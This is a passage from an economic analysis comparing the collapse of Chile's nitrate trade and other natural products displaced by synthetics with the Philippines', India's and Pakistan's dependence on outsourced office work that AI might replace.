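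The export duty had brought in money on every tonne, whether or not the producer made a profit. The state's shares in COSACH would pay only if money remained after the company had met its debts, which started at 1,564 million pesos, more than half its capital. The government gave up the safer income just as sales were collapsing, though the duty mattered less by then, having fallen to 24 per cent of revenue in 1929.

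In its first year COSACH could not sell all its output or repay its loans. It concentrated production in two large Guggenheim plants and left many of the older Shanks works idle, so the rescue eliminated jobs. By 1932 critics were complaining that the American companies had put in speculative bonds and promises of loans while the state contributed the land.

The government began liquidating COSACH in 1933. In January 1934 it created a sales corporation, COVENSA, which marketed all the producers' nitrate under a state monopoly. No company structure could have made up for a 92 per cent fall in exports, but COSACH was also too heavily indebted to wait for a recovery.

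### What happened to the workers

Nitrate works often closed with little notice. Nineteen stopped production on 31 December 1918 and 1 January 1919, putting about 5,000 people out of work. Families could not easily stay in the desert, because wages had ended and company stores were raising their prices. The state paid for passages home, but only for workers whose employment books showed that their works had closed. Of the 8,388 people who sailed in January and early February 1919, 5,943 were Peruvian. Others slept in army barracks at the port of Iquique and ate at soup kitchens.

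The next crisis was worse. Fuentealba Romero (2025), in *Obreros cesantes del salitre y crisis productiva*, quotes an official estimate that 95 per cent of workers in the two provinces, at least 55,000 people, were unemployed in 1921. That number is larger than the whole nitrate workforce of 1919, so it must include workers in other trades or everyone who lost work at some point in the year. The 45 per cent fall in nitrate employment between 1920 and 1922 is a more reliable measure. The government moved thousands of people south and opened shelters in Santiago and other cities, where crowding spread disease.

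When the works reopened in late 1922, recruiters lured men back north with false promises about wages and living conditions. By 1924 employers were short of labour. An official report suggested that some former miners had found easier lives and better pay in the centre and south. At about the same time, others were sleeping in the streets of Santiago.

Chilean policymakers, like the nitrate producers, treated unemployment as a passing problem. The social insurance law of 1924 covered sickness and old age but not unemployment, apparently because legislators thought it temporary and less urgent. In March and April 1926, recruiters were still sending hundreds of men north each month while works that had employed 6,000 or 7,000 people stood idle.

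After 1929 the industry shed 86 per cent of its workers. Fuentealba Romero cites the historian Julio Pinto's view that most who left this time never came back. *The Demographic Consequences* disputes the idea of a permanent exodus and finds only a limited, temporary fall in population in some nitrate districts. Rodríguez-Morales also finds no sign of mass departure from the north. The evidence suggests that the north lost many nitrate jobs but far fewer people. Some miners moved to copper, and others presumably stayed with less work or none.

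### Industry in the north and the centre

Rodríguez-Morales provides the most detailed evidence on what replaced nitrate. The study uses statistical yearbooks and censuses to build a yearly record of industry in up to 24 provinces from 1909 to 1951, then estimates how the collapse affected the nitrate north (Tarapacá and Antofagasta) and the business centre (Santiago and Valparaíso).

The main method, synthetic control, estimates what would have happened to a region without the collapse. It finds the weighted mix of other provinces that best matched the region before the collapse, then uses the later path of that mix as the estimate. "Synthetic" here refers to the weighted mix, not to synthetic nitrate. Neither the north's nor the centre's comparison group includes the other region. A second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, also weights the years and allows a constant gap between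 the region and its comparison. Rodríguez-Morales runs both methods twice, dating the collapse first to 1931 and then to 1928.

Three indices summarise the results. Scale measures the overall size of industry, and efficiency measures its sophistication. Concentration is the sum of the branches' squared shares, so it rises when a few branches dominate. Asterisks mark estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level.

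| Estimated effect | Synthetic control, 1931 | Difference-in-differences, 1931 | Synthetic control, 1928 | Difference-in-differences, 1928 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North: scale | −0.19 | −0.14 | −0.51 | −0.29 |
| North: efficiency | −0.19 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| North: concentration | 0.068* | 0.071* | 0.058* | 0.062* |
| Centre: scale | 1.94* | 0.99* | 2.00* | 1.05* |
| Centre: efficiency | 1.43* | 0.84* | 1.52* | 0.94* |
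| Centre: concentration | −0.029 | −0.016 | −0.027 | −0.014 |

Industry around Santiago and Valparaíso grew strongly, mostly in branches that already existed there, such as chemicals, textiles and metalworking. In the north, only food processing and papermaking expanded, and they grew too little to employ many former miners. Northern industry became about 7 per cent more concentrated, according to Rodríguez-Morales.

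Rodríguez-Morales concludes that industry in the centre became 2.7 to 7.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. This treats effects of 1 to 2 on the index of scale as changes in a logarithm. But according to the notes to the results, the index is standardised, with a mean of zero. If so, the effects are one to two standard deviations and cannot be converted into multiples. Separate estimates for production, wages and industrial assets do use logarithms and also show gains of about 1 to 2, so the multiples may hold for those measures.

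Even there, the size of the effect is doubtful, because Santiago and Valparaíso were Chile's main business provinces and an average of smaller ones may never have resembled them. The second method, which allows for a constant gap between them and that average, roughly halves the effect on scale.

The timing of the Depression is a harder problem. It hit Chile hardest from 1930 to 1932, largely or partly after each of the dates that Rodríguez-Morales tests, so the similar results for 1928 and 1931 cannot separate its effect from that of synthetic nitrate. The Depression also left Chile short of foreign currency. Luis Riveros's *La Gran Depresion* describes a country that had lost access to foreign loans and was running down its reserves. Imports shrank, so local factories could sell what foreigners had supplied before. The centre had been buying most of the imports and had the capital to replace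 them, so it would probably have gained from the shortage even if the nitrate industry had survived. Rodríguez-Morales acknowledges that this may account for part of the growth. The years to 1951 also include the Second World War and a state industrialisation programme that began in 1939.

The years before 1928 are also an imperfect baseline, because they include the nitrate crises of 1914, 1919, 1921 and 1926. The collapse affected the comparison provinces too, since nitrate duties had paid for public works across Chile and unemployed miners travelled south looking for jobs. If those provinces declined too, the estimates overstate the centre's gain and understate the north's loss. The north's results are also imprecise. The estimate for scale is −0.19 with a standard error of 0.30, which is compatible with a sizeable fall or a small rise, but not with a boom like the centre's.

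The contrast between the two regions is better established than the size of either effect. Rodríguez-Morales's explanation is that owners, managers and bankers in the centre could move their money and skills into other businesses, whereas the north was left with mining equipment and miners. Copper mining probably helped those miners more than manufacturing did, because it was nearby and needed similar skills.

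## Where substitutes won faster, slower or only in part

Indigo and nitrate exporters lost most of their trade to synthetic products, but outcomes varied for exporters of other natural materials. Madder, a plant whose roots dye cloth red, lost its market within about ten years. Jute lost most of its customers in rich countries over several decades, though Asian countries kept using it. Natural rubber has competed with mass-produced synthetic rubber since the Second World War, yet growers now sell far more natural rubber than they did then.

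### Madder and alizarin

World exports of madder were worth about £3.5 million in 1868. Holland and France were the main suppliers, and Scottish textile firms bought large amounts to dye cotton a bright, long-lasting colour called Turkey red.

Chemists worked out the structure of alizarin, madder's main colouring compound, in 1868. In June 1869, rival inventors in Germany and Britain applied for patents on ways of making it from coal tar. According to the Open University, production of synthetic alizarin soon passed 400 tonnes a year, at less than half the price of the natural dye.

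Dyers could switch from madder to synthetic alizarin with little trouble. They put alizarin powder or paste in the dye bath instead of ground roots, and used less of it because it was more concentrated (Wertz, Quye and France, 2017, *Taking historical chemistry to the bench*). They accepted the slight difference in colour from madder. Many were already changing their recipes because a new oil treatment was cutting the time needed to dye Turkey red from weeks to days.

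The makers could have charged even less. HackerNoon's *The Alizarine Industry* reprints an account of a lecture from about 1883, shortly before the patents expired. Alizarin paste then sold for 30 pence a pound, and the lecturer thought makers would still earn a "handsome profit" at half that price. A madder grower who compared his costs with the market price would have underestimated how far his competitors could lower their prices.

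Engel's *Coloring Markets* disputes the usual account of synthetic dyes. It argues from British and German price and trade data that they reached the mass market only in the 1880s and had no large cost advantage over cheap natural dyes. It attributes their success to makers who outmanoeuvred the traditional merchants. That may well be true of synthetic dyes as a group, but alizarin looks like an exception, because it was much cheaper than madder and replaced it in the 1870s. Business tactics also mattered for alizarin, since its makers agreed among themselves on output and prices.

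Alizarin was only one cause of the Dutch growers' decline. They had been losing ground since about 1820 to French competitors, who used factory methods to process the roots while the Dutch kept to craft methods.

### Jute and polypropylene

Chemists first made usable polypropylene in 1954, and companies began selling it in 1957. As late as the mid-1960s, people in the jute trade saw synthetics as a threat only in small markets such as rope and twine. This was reasonable because jute was still cheaper. Boyce reports that jute cloth cost 37 per cent less than synthetic cloth in 1967–69, but 48 per cent more in 1970–75.

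The Vietnam War probably helped to reverse the price gap, because chemical companies built large new plants to meet the demand for sandbags. They were also spending tens of millions of dollars on research, while jute research had almost stopped. Polypropylene is also lighter, so a tonne of polypropylene cloth can replace about 3.2 tonnes of jute cloth. By 1973 the World Bank thought that synthetics producers had gone from wanting a share of jute's main markets to expecting to take them over completely.

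Higher oil prices did not rescue jute, which still cost 42 per cent more than synthetic cloth on average during the 1980s. Some people had hoped they would, and UNCTAD's *Review of problems of, and policies for, natural products facing competition* (1974) considered the question within a year of the first oil shock.

Jute use in industrialised countries fell from 1.6 million tonnes in 1966 to 725,000 in 1988. Boyce's import figures for North America and western Europe show a much steeper fall, but they probably leave out yarn and cloth. UNCTAD and FAO's *Recent, Current and Prospective Developments in the World Jute Economy* (1999), a survey by the United Nations' trade and agriculture bodies, puts yarn exports from Bangladesh, India and Thailand at about 200,000 tonnes a year, mostly to Europe.

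European mills spun about 300,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s, but the last large ones closed in 1997 because British yarn cost twice as much as Asian yarn. Asian exporters took over the spinning and earned more from each tonne of fibre, but their total earnings fell because they sold much less.

World consumption, by contrast, hardly changed, going from 3.4 million tonnes in 1966 to 3.3 million in 1988, because developing countries increased their use from 1.8 million to 2.6 million. Most of the later growth was in the countries that grow jute. When an Indian mill sells sacks to an Indian grain merchant, it keeps its workers employed but earns the country no foreign currency. Output figures therefore don't show most of the export loss. The share of the world's jute that crossed a border, as fibre or finished goods, fell from about 72 per cent in 1968–70 to 40 per cent in 1995–97.

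Government rules sustained part of this home demand. By the late 1980s, Indian law reserved a share of the packaging of cement, fertiliser and farm goods for jute. India was the world's largest market for jute in 1999, and UNCTAD and FAO warned that Indian consumption might fall if the rules changed. The law kept mills busy, but the businesses that had to use jute sacks, or their customers, paid for the protection.

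Sheltered demand may also have made the jute mills less competitive, since mills with guaranteed customers have less reason to improve. Moulik, Shukla and Varma (1990), in *Rejuvenation of Jute Industry*, list reliance on it as one cause of the industry's crisis, along with synthetic substitutes and unstable fibre prices. But the crisis could also have led to the shelter, because struggling mills have more reason to ask for protection.

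Bangladesh had a smaller home market for jute to fall back on. In the early 1990s about 25 million people, a quarter of the population, depended on growing or processing jute. Farms under 2.5 acres planted jute on 10.4 per cent of their sown area, compared with 7.4 per cent on the largest farms, so poorer households were more exposed. The country later built up a clothing industry, and jute now matters little to its export earnings, according to the Bangladesh Enterprise Institute's *Reviving Exports of Jute Products from Bangladesh*. Many jute growers did not benefit directly from the growth of the clothing industry.

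Forecasters were too hopeful about jute's remaining markets. The World Bank's *World demand prospects for jute* (1987) expected sacks to do well in many developing countries. Consumption there grew by about 1.3 per cent a year until 1997, but plastic sacks were spreading in Africa and Latin America, and China could already make more than it needed. World jute output then fell to an average of 2.6 million tonnes in 1998–2000, and FAO attributes the fall to cheaper polypropylene. The safest uses left were sacks for products such as coffee and cocoa, and backing for high-quality woven carpets. New products such as shopping bags and geotextiles brought in little. India, the largest supplier, exported only $17 million of them in 1996–97.

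Boyce argues that jute lost partly because plastic makers did not pay for their pollution. Adding estimated costs for air pollution, disposal and carbon (at $50 a tonne) cuts jute's 1990 price premium over plastic from 35 per cent to 5 per cent. Boyce leaves out several toxic pollutants, so a full accounting might have made jute cheaper. But buyers did not face those costs, and growing environmental awareness in the 1990s did little to raise jute's sales.

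### Natural and synthetic rubber

Before the Second World War, synthetic rubber made up about 2 per cent of world rubber consumption. Then Japan's entry into the war cut the United States and western Europe off from the Asian plantations. The US government launched a crash programme to make synthetic rubber, and by the end of the war American factories were producing a million tonnes a year.

According to the World Bank's *An Econometric Model of The World Rubber Economy*, natural rubber's share of the market fell from 57.3 per cent in 1951–53 to 32.7 per cent in 1971–73, but growers were selling almost twice as much rubber by the end of that period.

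Growers could lose market share and still sell as much rubber if total demand grew fast enough. Natural rubber's share fell to 0.57 times its starting level over the twenty years, so the whole market had to grow by 75 per cent, or about 2.8 per cent a year, for growers to sell the same tonnage. Between 1948 and 1973 world rubber consumption grew by 6.3 per cent a year, largely because more people were buying cars. Japan, for example, had one car per thousand people in 1950 and 134 per thousand in 1973.

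Much of synthetic rubber's market share also came from demand that growers could not have met, rather than from customers they had lost. A rubber tree takes about six years to start producing latex, and the interwar slump and the war had left too few trees. UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, found that growers sold everything they produced in the 1960s, and that rubber would have been extremely scarce and expensive without the synthetic industry.

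Growers still felt the competition through prices. Synthetic rubber became cheaper as factories grew and improved their methods, which forced down the price of natural rubber. Buyers adjusted slowly. The World Bank estimated that when natural rubber's price rose by 1 per cent relative to synthetic rubber's, its market share fell by 0.14 per cent in the short term and 1.22 per cent in the long term.

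Asian rubber growers survived the lower prices by raising their yields. They planted better varieties, used chemical stimulants to increase the flow of latex and improved their processing. Malaysia's output more than doubled between 1955–57 and 1972–74, while Indonesia's rose by only 19 per cent. Indigo planters had also tried a better variety, but without lasting success. Rubber planters who did not want to compete could grow oil palm instead.

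Synthetic rubber was also less suited to some uses. Manufacturers preferred natural rubber for the tyres of aircraft and giant trucks because it is strong and resists tearing. Growers then benefited by chance from the spread of radial tyres, which need a higher proportion of natural rubber than the older bias-belted type. Radials spread in Europe from the mid-1960s and in North America and Japan in the early 1970s. The 1973–74 oil shock also helped growers by raising the cost of making synthetic rubber.

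Natural rubber now accounts for 48 per cent of world rubber production, or about 14 million tonnes a year, according to *Rubber* (2021), a summary by the French agricultural research centre CIRAD. Its output has more than quadrupled since the early 1970s. Natural rubber recovered market share partly because the buyers changed. In the 1990s consumption of natural rubber rose by 32 per cent, while consumption of synthetic rubber rose by only 4 per cent. FAO attributes this mainly to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had used a great deal of rubber but very little natural rubber.

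The whole rubber market also kept growing. The world used 10.5 million tonnes in 1972–74. Tires & Parts' *Latest World Rubber Industry Outlook now available from IRSG* (2020) reports an estimate of 25.2 million tonnes for 2020 after a pandemic fall of 12.6 per cent, which implies about 28.8 million tonnes in 2019.

### Comparing the five cases

In the table, laboratory time starts at the first successful synthesis, except for rubber, where it runs from the early 1930s to wartime mass production. Several dates are approximate, and the figure for madder comes from general accounts of the trade.

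| Product | Years from laboratory to sale | Years from sale to losing half the market | Closeness of the substitute | Total demand | Exporter's alternatives | Owners of the new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madder | About 1 | Probably under 10 | Same main dye compound | Growing | Other crops | German and British dye makers |
| Indigo | 17 | Under 10 | Same dye compound, but purer | Uncertain | Sugar, tobacco and other crops | German chemical companies |
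| Nitrate | About 4 | 9 to 16 by share, about 17 by tonnage | Same plant nutrient | Growing fast | Copper in the north, manufacturing in the centre | German companies at first, then others |
| Jute | 3 | Nearly 30 in rich countries | Close for most sacks, less so for woven carpets | Weakened by bulk handling | Rice, and later clothing exports | Large petrochemical companies |
| Natural rubber | About 10 | 15 to 18 by share, but tonnage grew | Partial | Growing by 6.3 per cent a year | Oil palm | Petrochemical companies and tyre makers |

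The best predictor of how fast a substitute won is how closely it matched the original. Dyers who used madder or indigo could buy the same colouring compound from a factory, and both natural dyes lost half their market within a decade. Jute and natural rubber competed with materials that had different strengths and weaknesses, and they lost their markets more slowly.

The time a substitute spent in the laboratory is a poor predictor of how quickly it won once on sale. Synthetic indigo took far longer than alizarin to reach the market, yet both then replaced the natural dyes quickly. Ownership cannot explain why some substitutes won faster or more fully than others, because companies in industrial countries controlled the new technology in all five cases, but it helps explain why the exporting countries received so little of the profit.

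Chile lost out even though demand was growing, because factories could meet the increase more cheaply than its mines could. An exporting country's other options affected how much the country and its people lost, but had little effect on whether buyers switched.

An exporter is more likely to keep a large market under these conditions:

- Some large group of buyers needs a property that the substitute lacks, and will pay for it.
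- Total demand grows fast enough to make up for the exporter's falling share.
- The exporter can cut its own costs roughly as fast as the makers of the substitute cut theirs.
- Buyers have to change their equipment or recipes to switch, which gives the exporter more time but does not protect it permanently.

Natural rubber met all four conditions to some degree. Indigo's only real protection was the preference of some woollen dyers, who were too few to support the industry.

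### How far these cases can be trusted

The table compares five cases on six features, so several explanations could fit it equally well. Wars and the Depression also complicate the comparison. The First World War built up the synthetic nitrogen industry, the Second World War created large-scale synthetic rubber production, and the Depression hit nitrate just as its competitors were expanding. Without those events, the same substitutes might have won more slowly.

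The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger. Historians write about indigo and nitrate because their collapse was dramatic, and few people study synthetics that failed. The table omits BASF's first indigo product, launched in 1880, which would count as a failure. Including natural rubber only partly corrects the bias, because rubber is also a famous case, known for having survived.

A study of many products gives a better idea of what usually happens. In UNCTAD's *International Monetary and Financial Issues for the 1990s* (1995), the economist Alfred Maizels analysed rich market economies' consumption of 17 natural materials, from cotton and jute to copper and tin. Maizels divided its growth into three parts, in per cent a year:

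| | 1963–65 to 1971–73 | 1971–73 to 1978–80 | 1978–80 to 1984–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in consumption of natural materials | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Due to industrial growth | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Due to synthetic substitution | −2.9 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Due to changes in materials used per unit of output | 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

Compounded over the 21 years, the substitution rates imply that consumption was about 31 per cent lower than it would have been without synthetics. Boyce's figure of 48 per cent, derived from the same rates, appears too high. A 31 per cent loss is serious but far smaller than the losses for indigo or nitrate. It is also an average across very different materials, including metals that plastics could replace in only some uses, so it is a poor guide to the risk facing any one exporter.

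Maizels names Tanzania, which exported sisal, and Bangladesh among the countries that synthetics hurt most. Cotton and wool producers stayed competitive through technical improvements that let them sell their products as quality fibres. But research spending on many natural materials was probably less than 1 per cent of the value of output, a far smaller share than synthetics makers spent.

Synthetics displaced natural materials most between the mid-1960s and early 1970s, but this was easy to overlook because industry was booming and consumption of the natural products was still growing by 3.2 per cent a year. Consumption began to fall only around 1980, mainly because industrial growth had slowed.

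## Measuring how much an economy depends on exported services

The Philippine economy relies much more than Pakistan's on office work done for foreign clients, so losing a tenth of that work would damage it far more. Analysts compare countries by measuring how much these exports contribute to national income, foreign-currency earnings, employment and taxes. A country can depend heavily on an export for one of these and hardly at all for another.

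### From revenue to domestic value added

The usual headline figure is an industry's revenue divided by GDP. AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, reports that the Philippine IT-BPM industry earned $38 billion in 2024, equal to 8.2 per cent of GDP. But GDP leaves out the cost of imported inputs, while revenue includes it. Revenue also includes profits that belong to foreign owners. To find what the country keeps, the analyst subtracts both:

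domestic value added = export revenue − imported inputs − profits sent abroad

Official statistics on value added usually subtract imports but not profits that leave the country, because GDP counts profits where companies earn them. Measuring what the country's residents would lose requires subtracting those profits too.

According to the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), IT-BPM firms spent about 44 of every 100 pesos of revenue on pay and 42 on other costs, leaving a surplus of 14. Much of the 42 pesos also stays in the country. *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025) lists property, staffing services, electricity and banking among the industry's main purchases. But part of the electricity bill may go abroad to pay for imported fuel.

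Economists trace these payments with input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other. The total output needed to supply final customers is (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *A* is the table of domestic purchases per peso of output, *I* is the identity matrix and *f* is sales to final customers. Multiplying each industry's output by its value added per peso gives the income created along the whole supply chain, and multiplying it by imports per peso gives the amount spent abroad.

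Tsang (2025), in *Growth Potential and Structural Challenges in the Philippines*, applied this method to the 2022 Philippine tables and found that IT-BPM had higher domestic value added and lower import content than manufacturing or tourism. The result is only approximate for exporters because Tsang used the category "other business activities", which also includes firms that serve local customers. The method also counts foreign owners' profits as domestic value added.

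If a fifth of the 42 pesos ends up paying for imports and half the surplus goes to foreign owners, about 85 pesos stay in the Philippines. If half the 42 pesos and the whole surplus go abroad, about 65 stay. Tsang's results support the higher figure. Applied to AMRO's $38 billion, these shares give a rough range for domestic value added of $25 billion to $32 billion, or 5.3 to 6.9 per cent of GDP.

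Another official figure suggests that 8.2 per cent is too high. BusinessWorld's *PHL digital economy's share to GDP dropped in 2023* (2024) puts the value added of the entire Philippine digital economy, which includes telecommunications and online shopping, at 8.4 per cent of GDP. Outsourcing is unlikely to account for nearly all of that.

### Foreign currency

AMRO also reports that IT-BPM brought in about 64 per cent of Philippine services exports in 2024. That share is inconsistent with the $38 billion revenue figure, because together they imply total services exports of $59 billion. The central bank expected only $52.6 billion in 2025, according to the Daily Guardian's *PH BOP deficit to persist amid global trade risks*. It projected outsourcing receipts of $33.5 billion, which is 64 per cent of its total, while the industry's figure for 2025 was $40 billion.

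Part of the difference may be sales to Philippine clients, which bring in no foreign currency. Working back from the central bank's 5 per cent growth rate gives exports of about $32 billion in 2024. Domestic value added would then be 4.5 to 5.8 per cent of GDP.

Filipinos working abroad sent home $35.6 billion in 2025, according to Metrobank. Outsourcing therefore ranks first or second as a source of foreign currency, depending on whose figure one uses. On the central bank's projections, it provides about 38 per cent of services exports and remittances combined. Including goods exports would lower that share, but Philippine factories use many imported parts, so they spend more of their export earnings abroad than outsourcing firms do.

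A country also buys services from foreigners, so the balance between sales and purchases matters. PIDS's *PHL services trade slumps in 2024* reports Philippine surpluses of $15.6 billion in "other business services" and $5.9 billion in telecommunications, computer and information services. These two categories contain most outsourcing, and their surpluses more than covered the country's deficits in transport, travel, finance and insurance.

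### Direct and indirect jobs

The industry employed 1.8 million people in 2024, or 3.8 per cent of all Philippine workers. It also supports jobs among its suppliers and in the shops where its staff spend their wages. In its development plan, the government expected one million new IT-BPM jobs to create another 1.1 million indirectly. At that ratio, the present workforce would support about 2 million other jobs, and direct and indirect jobs together would make up 8 per cent of national employment.

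This is a planning ratio, and it may be too high. If firms spend 42 centavos of each peso of sales on suppliers, and those suppliers spend the same share on theirs, each peso of sales generates about 0.7 pesos of sales for suppliers (0.42 + 0.18 and so on). An average IT-BPM worker brings in about a million pesos a year, so suppliers would receive about 700,000. Formal Philippine businesses take in about 3.3 million pesos per worker, which implies only one supplier job for every five in IT-BPM, or fewer than 400,000 in total. Informal businesses use more labour for each peso, and workers' own spending adds more jobs, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates.

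U and colleagues also report an output multiplier of 6.7, which would mean that each peso of outsourcing sales produced 6.7 pesos of output. The industry spends far too little on suppliers for that to be possible. The figure may instead measure how much other industries rely on IT-BPM as a supplier.

### Taxes after incentives

The tax breaks that helped draw outsourcing firms to the Philippines also limit how much those firms contribute to government revenue. Under the rules described in Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020), a firm in a special economic zone paid 5 per cent of its gross income once its tax holiday ended, in place of the 30 per cent corporate tax and all other national and local taxes. A firm with revenue of 100 million pesos, direct costs of 70 million and overheads of 16 million would owe 1.5 million, compared with 4.2 million in ordinary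 corporate tax. Later laws have changed the terms.

No published figure shows how much IT-BPM firms pay in total tax, but Manila Bulletin's *Tax incentives for investors leave gov't ₱147-billion short in 2024* (2026) gives figures that set an upper limit for those with incentives. Firms receiving incentives paid 235 billion pesos in tax in 2024. Energy and manufacturing companies paid 157 billion of it, leaving 79 billion for every other industry, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. If government revenue is about a sixth of GDP, IT-BPM firms with incentives provided less than 2 per cent of it. The Fiscal Incentives Review Board, which oversees the scheme, counts workers' income tax as part of what firms pay. Including firms without incentives, and the sales tax that workers pay when they shop, would raise the total.

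The board also estimates that the government gave up 382 billion pesos in tax across all industries. This figure helps judge whether the incentives are worthwhile, but it should not be subtracted from taxes paid when measuring dependence, because the treasury never had the money and some firms might not have come without the tax breaks. The board suspects that many outsourcing firms would have come anyway. According to Outsource Accelerator's *BPOs should consider waiving tax incentives*, the board found that most of these firms paid dividends larger than their tax savings. The industry's contribution to the budget is therefore small partly because the government chose to offer the incentives.

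### Why official and industry counts differ

For 2021, the official survey recorded 849,058 IT-BPM workers and revenue of 848 billion pesos. The industry association, IBPAP, reported 1.44 million workers and $29.5 billion, or about 1.45 trillion pesos at that year's average exchange rate. Both IBPAP figures are about 1.7 times the official ones, so revenue per worker is about a million pesos in both sources. The gap therefore seems to come from how many firms each source includes in the industry rather than from differences in the typical firm.

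U and colleagues note that the survey covers only formal businesses, but that probably explains little of the gap, because large call centres are formal businesses. Classification may explain more, since statisticians could classify a bank's support office as banking. The central bank's BSP Research Academy found 1,098 firms in the central bank's data for 2013 and 1,403 in the economic zone authority's data for August 2021. The official survey counted 2,205 that year.

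The sources also disagree about growth. The Manila Times (2025) reports that the official count of IT-BPM employment rose 0.7 per cent in 2022, while IBPAP's rose 9 per cent. Anyone looking for early signs of damage from AI should therefore follow a single source over time.

On the survey's narrower count, revenue was only 4.4 per cent of GDP in 2021, and domestic value added would be about 3 to 4 per cent. But the survey is a poor guide to exports. It attributes just 37 per cent of the industry's revenue to foreign customers, which is hard to believe for an industry built on serving them. It also reports that foreign revenue grew by 63 per cent in a year when total revenue grew by 15 per cent, which is doubtful. The foreign share may be too low because some firms bill a local affiliate, which then charges the foreign client. The central bank's figures are better for measuring foreign-currency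 earnings, and the survey is most useful for showing how firms divide their spending.

Figures for different kinds of work also need care. AMRO says contact centres provide 89 per cent of the industry's jobs, but this share probably includes business processing as well as phone calls. The World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025) lists 1.6 million workers in contact centres, 250,000 in back offices, 190,000 in health care services and nearly 180,000 in IT. These add up to 2.2 million, but the study puts the whole industry at 1.82 million, so the categories must overlap. In the official survey, customer service, telemarketing and other call-centre work together make up 76 per cent of jobs.

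### India, Pakistan and the problem of multinationals

India's technology services industry earns about $265 billion a year, equal to nearly 7 per cent of GDP, according to *India's Technology Services* (2026), a report from NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute. The report calls this figure the industry's contribution to GDP, but it is again revenue, and it includes sales to Indian customers.

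Bjurman Bergman and Wang provide an estimate for exports alone. India had 6.0 per cent of the world's $4.25 trillion in digitally delivered services exports in 2023, or about $255 billion. This total, which includes services such as finance, would be 6.7 per cent of the GDP implied by NITI Aayog's figures. If India keeps the same share of export revenue as the Philippines, 65 to 85 per cent, the domestic value added is 4.4 to 5.7 per cent of GDP. India may keep more of the profits than the Philippines does, because several of its largest outsourcing firms are Indian, but those firms also pay staff who work at clients' offices abroad.

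India's total services exports averaged $34 billion a month from July to November 2025, or about $410 billion a year, according to the Reserve Bank of India. Digital exports in 2023 equal 62 per cent of that annual figure, but their share of 2023 services exports was probably higher because the total has grown since. The industry employs more than 5 million people, only about 1 per cent of India's workforce.

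Pakistan sells much less but publishes detailed trade figures. The Pakistan Business Council's *Pakistan's Trade of Services Data* puts telecommunications, computer and information services at $2.24 billion for July to December 2025, or 47 per cent of services exports. Other business services earned another $1.01 billion. At that rate the two categories would bring in $6.5 billion a year, about 1.6 per cent of an economy of roughly $400 billion. They make up a larger share of services exports than outsourcing does in the Philippines, but Pakistan's total services exports are small.

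Global capability centres (GCCs) complicate all these figures because their only customer is usually their own parent company. The parent sets the centre's payment, commonly its costs plus a small margin, and that payment is recorded as the export. If an American bank moves work from an outsourcing firm in Manila to its own office there, recorded exports may fall even if wages and jobs stay the same. The problem is larger in India. Jack Madrid, the head of IBPAP, told Metrobank that India's GCCs alone were as big as the whole Philippine IT-BPM industry, which had about 150 such centres.

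Multinationals make Ireland's exports look too large. Its computer services exports grew tenfold between early 2012 and early 2025, according to DBnomics' *Current Account Exports*. Much of this revenue belongs to foreign technology companies that book sales there, so it is a poor measure of Irish incomes. Bjurman Bergman and Wang leave Ireland out of their country comparison for this reason.

### Comparison with Chile's nitrate

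The table uses the latest available figures, so the years differ. A dash means that the sources give no comparable figure.

| Measure | Philippines | India | Pakistan | Chile's nitrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or exports, % of GDP | 6.9 to 8.2 | About 7 | 1.1 to 1.6 | – |
| Domestic value added, % of GDP (estimated) | 4.5 to 6.9 | 4.4 to 5.7 | 0.7 to 1.4 | – |
| Share of export earnings | 64% of services exports | Over 60% of services exports | 47 to 68% of services exports | Over 75% of all exports at its peak |
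| Direct jobs | 1.8 million (3.8% of workers) | Over 5 million (about 1%) | – | 44,498 in 1919 (3.3%) |
| Share of government revenue | Probably about 2% or less | – | – | Over 50% at its peak |

The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about the same share of workers as Chile's nitrate mines did. Its share of all exports must be below 64 per cent, since that figure covers only services. The industry matters far less to the government's budget than nitrate did to Chile's, so its collapse would hurt public finances less directly than the loss of nitrate duties did. The greater danger is to the currency, because the country uses the industry's dollar earnings to pay for imports.

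Like India, the Philippines also depends heavily on American clients, who account for 64 per cent of the foreign revenue in the official survey.

### The World Bank's four groups

Bjurman Bergman and Wang sort countries by their digital services exports as a share of GDP and by digital skills. They measure skills by how often people upload code to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, for every 1,000 residents aged 18 to 35. The median on each measure divides the countries into four groups:

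- Digital export leaders have high exports and high skills.
- High-skilled, high-potential economies, such as Vietnam, have the skills but export little so far.
- Mature lower-skilled exporters, such as the Philippines, earn a lot from work that mostly needs less advanced skills.
- Emerging builders, such as Uzbekistan, are low on both measures.

The study shows each country's AI use separately, because experience with AI may help a country adapt. It measures AI use by visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user in March 2024, and does not use this measure to group countries.

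The authors consider mature lower-skilled exporters the most vulnerable, since AI could displace their workers while better-equipped countries gain the new business. They think India is more likely to benefit because it also exports research and consulting.

The grouping is useful for a first comparison, but it is a poor guide to how large a country's losses would be. It uses gross exports, so it has the same weakness as the 8.2 per cent figure for the Philippines. Because the dividing lines are medians, a country can change groups when others grow, even if nothing changes at home. GitHub activity also doesn't measure the skills of a Filipino nurse who reviews American insurance claims, and it counts programming as a strength even though AI now does it well. The authors acknowledge that programming skill does not protect a country from AI, but they use it as a sign that workers could learn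 other complex jobs.

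## Testing whether AI can replace call-centre, back-office and software work

An analyst who knows how much a country earns from office work still has to find out whether AI can do that work. Forecasts often start from exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. The scores help an analyst decide which occupations to examine, but a high score can mean either that AI will replace workers or that it will make them more productive.

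### How exposure scores work

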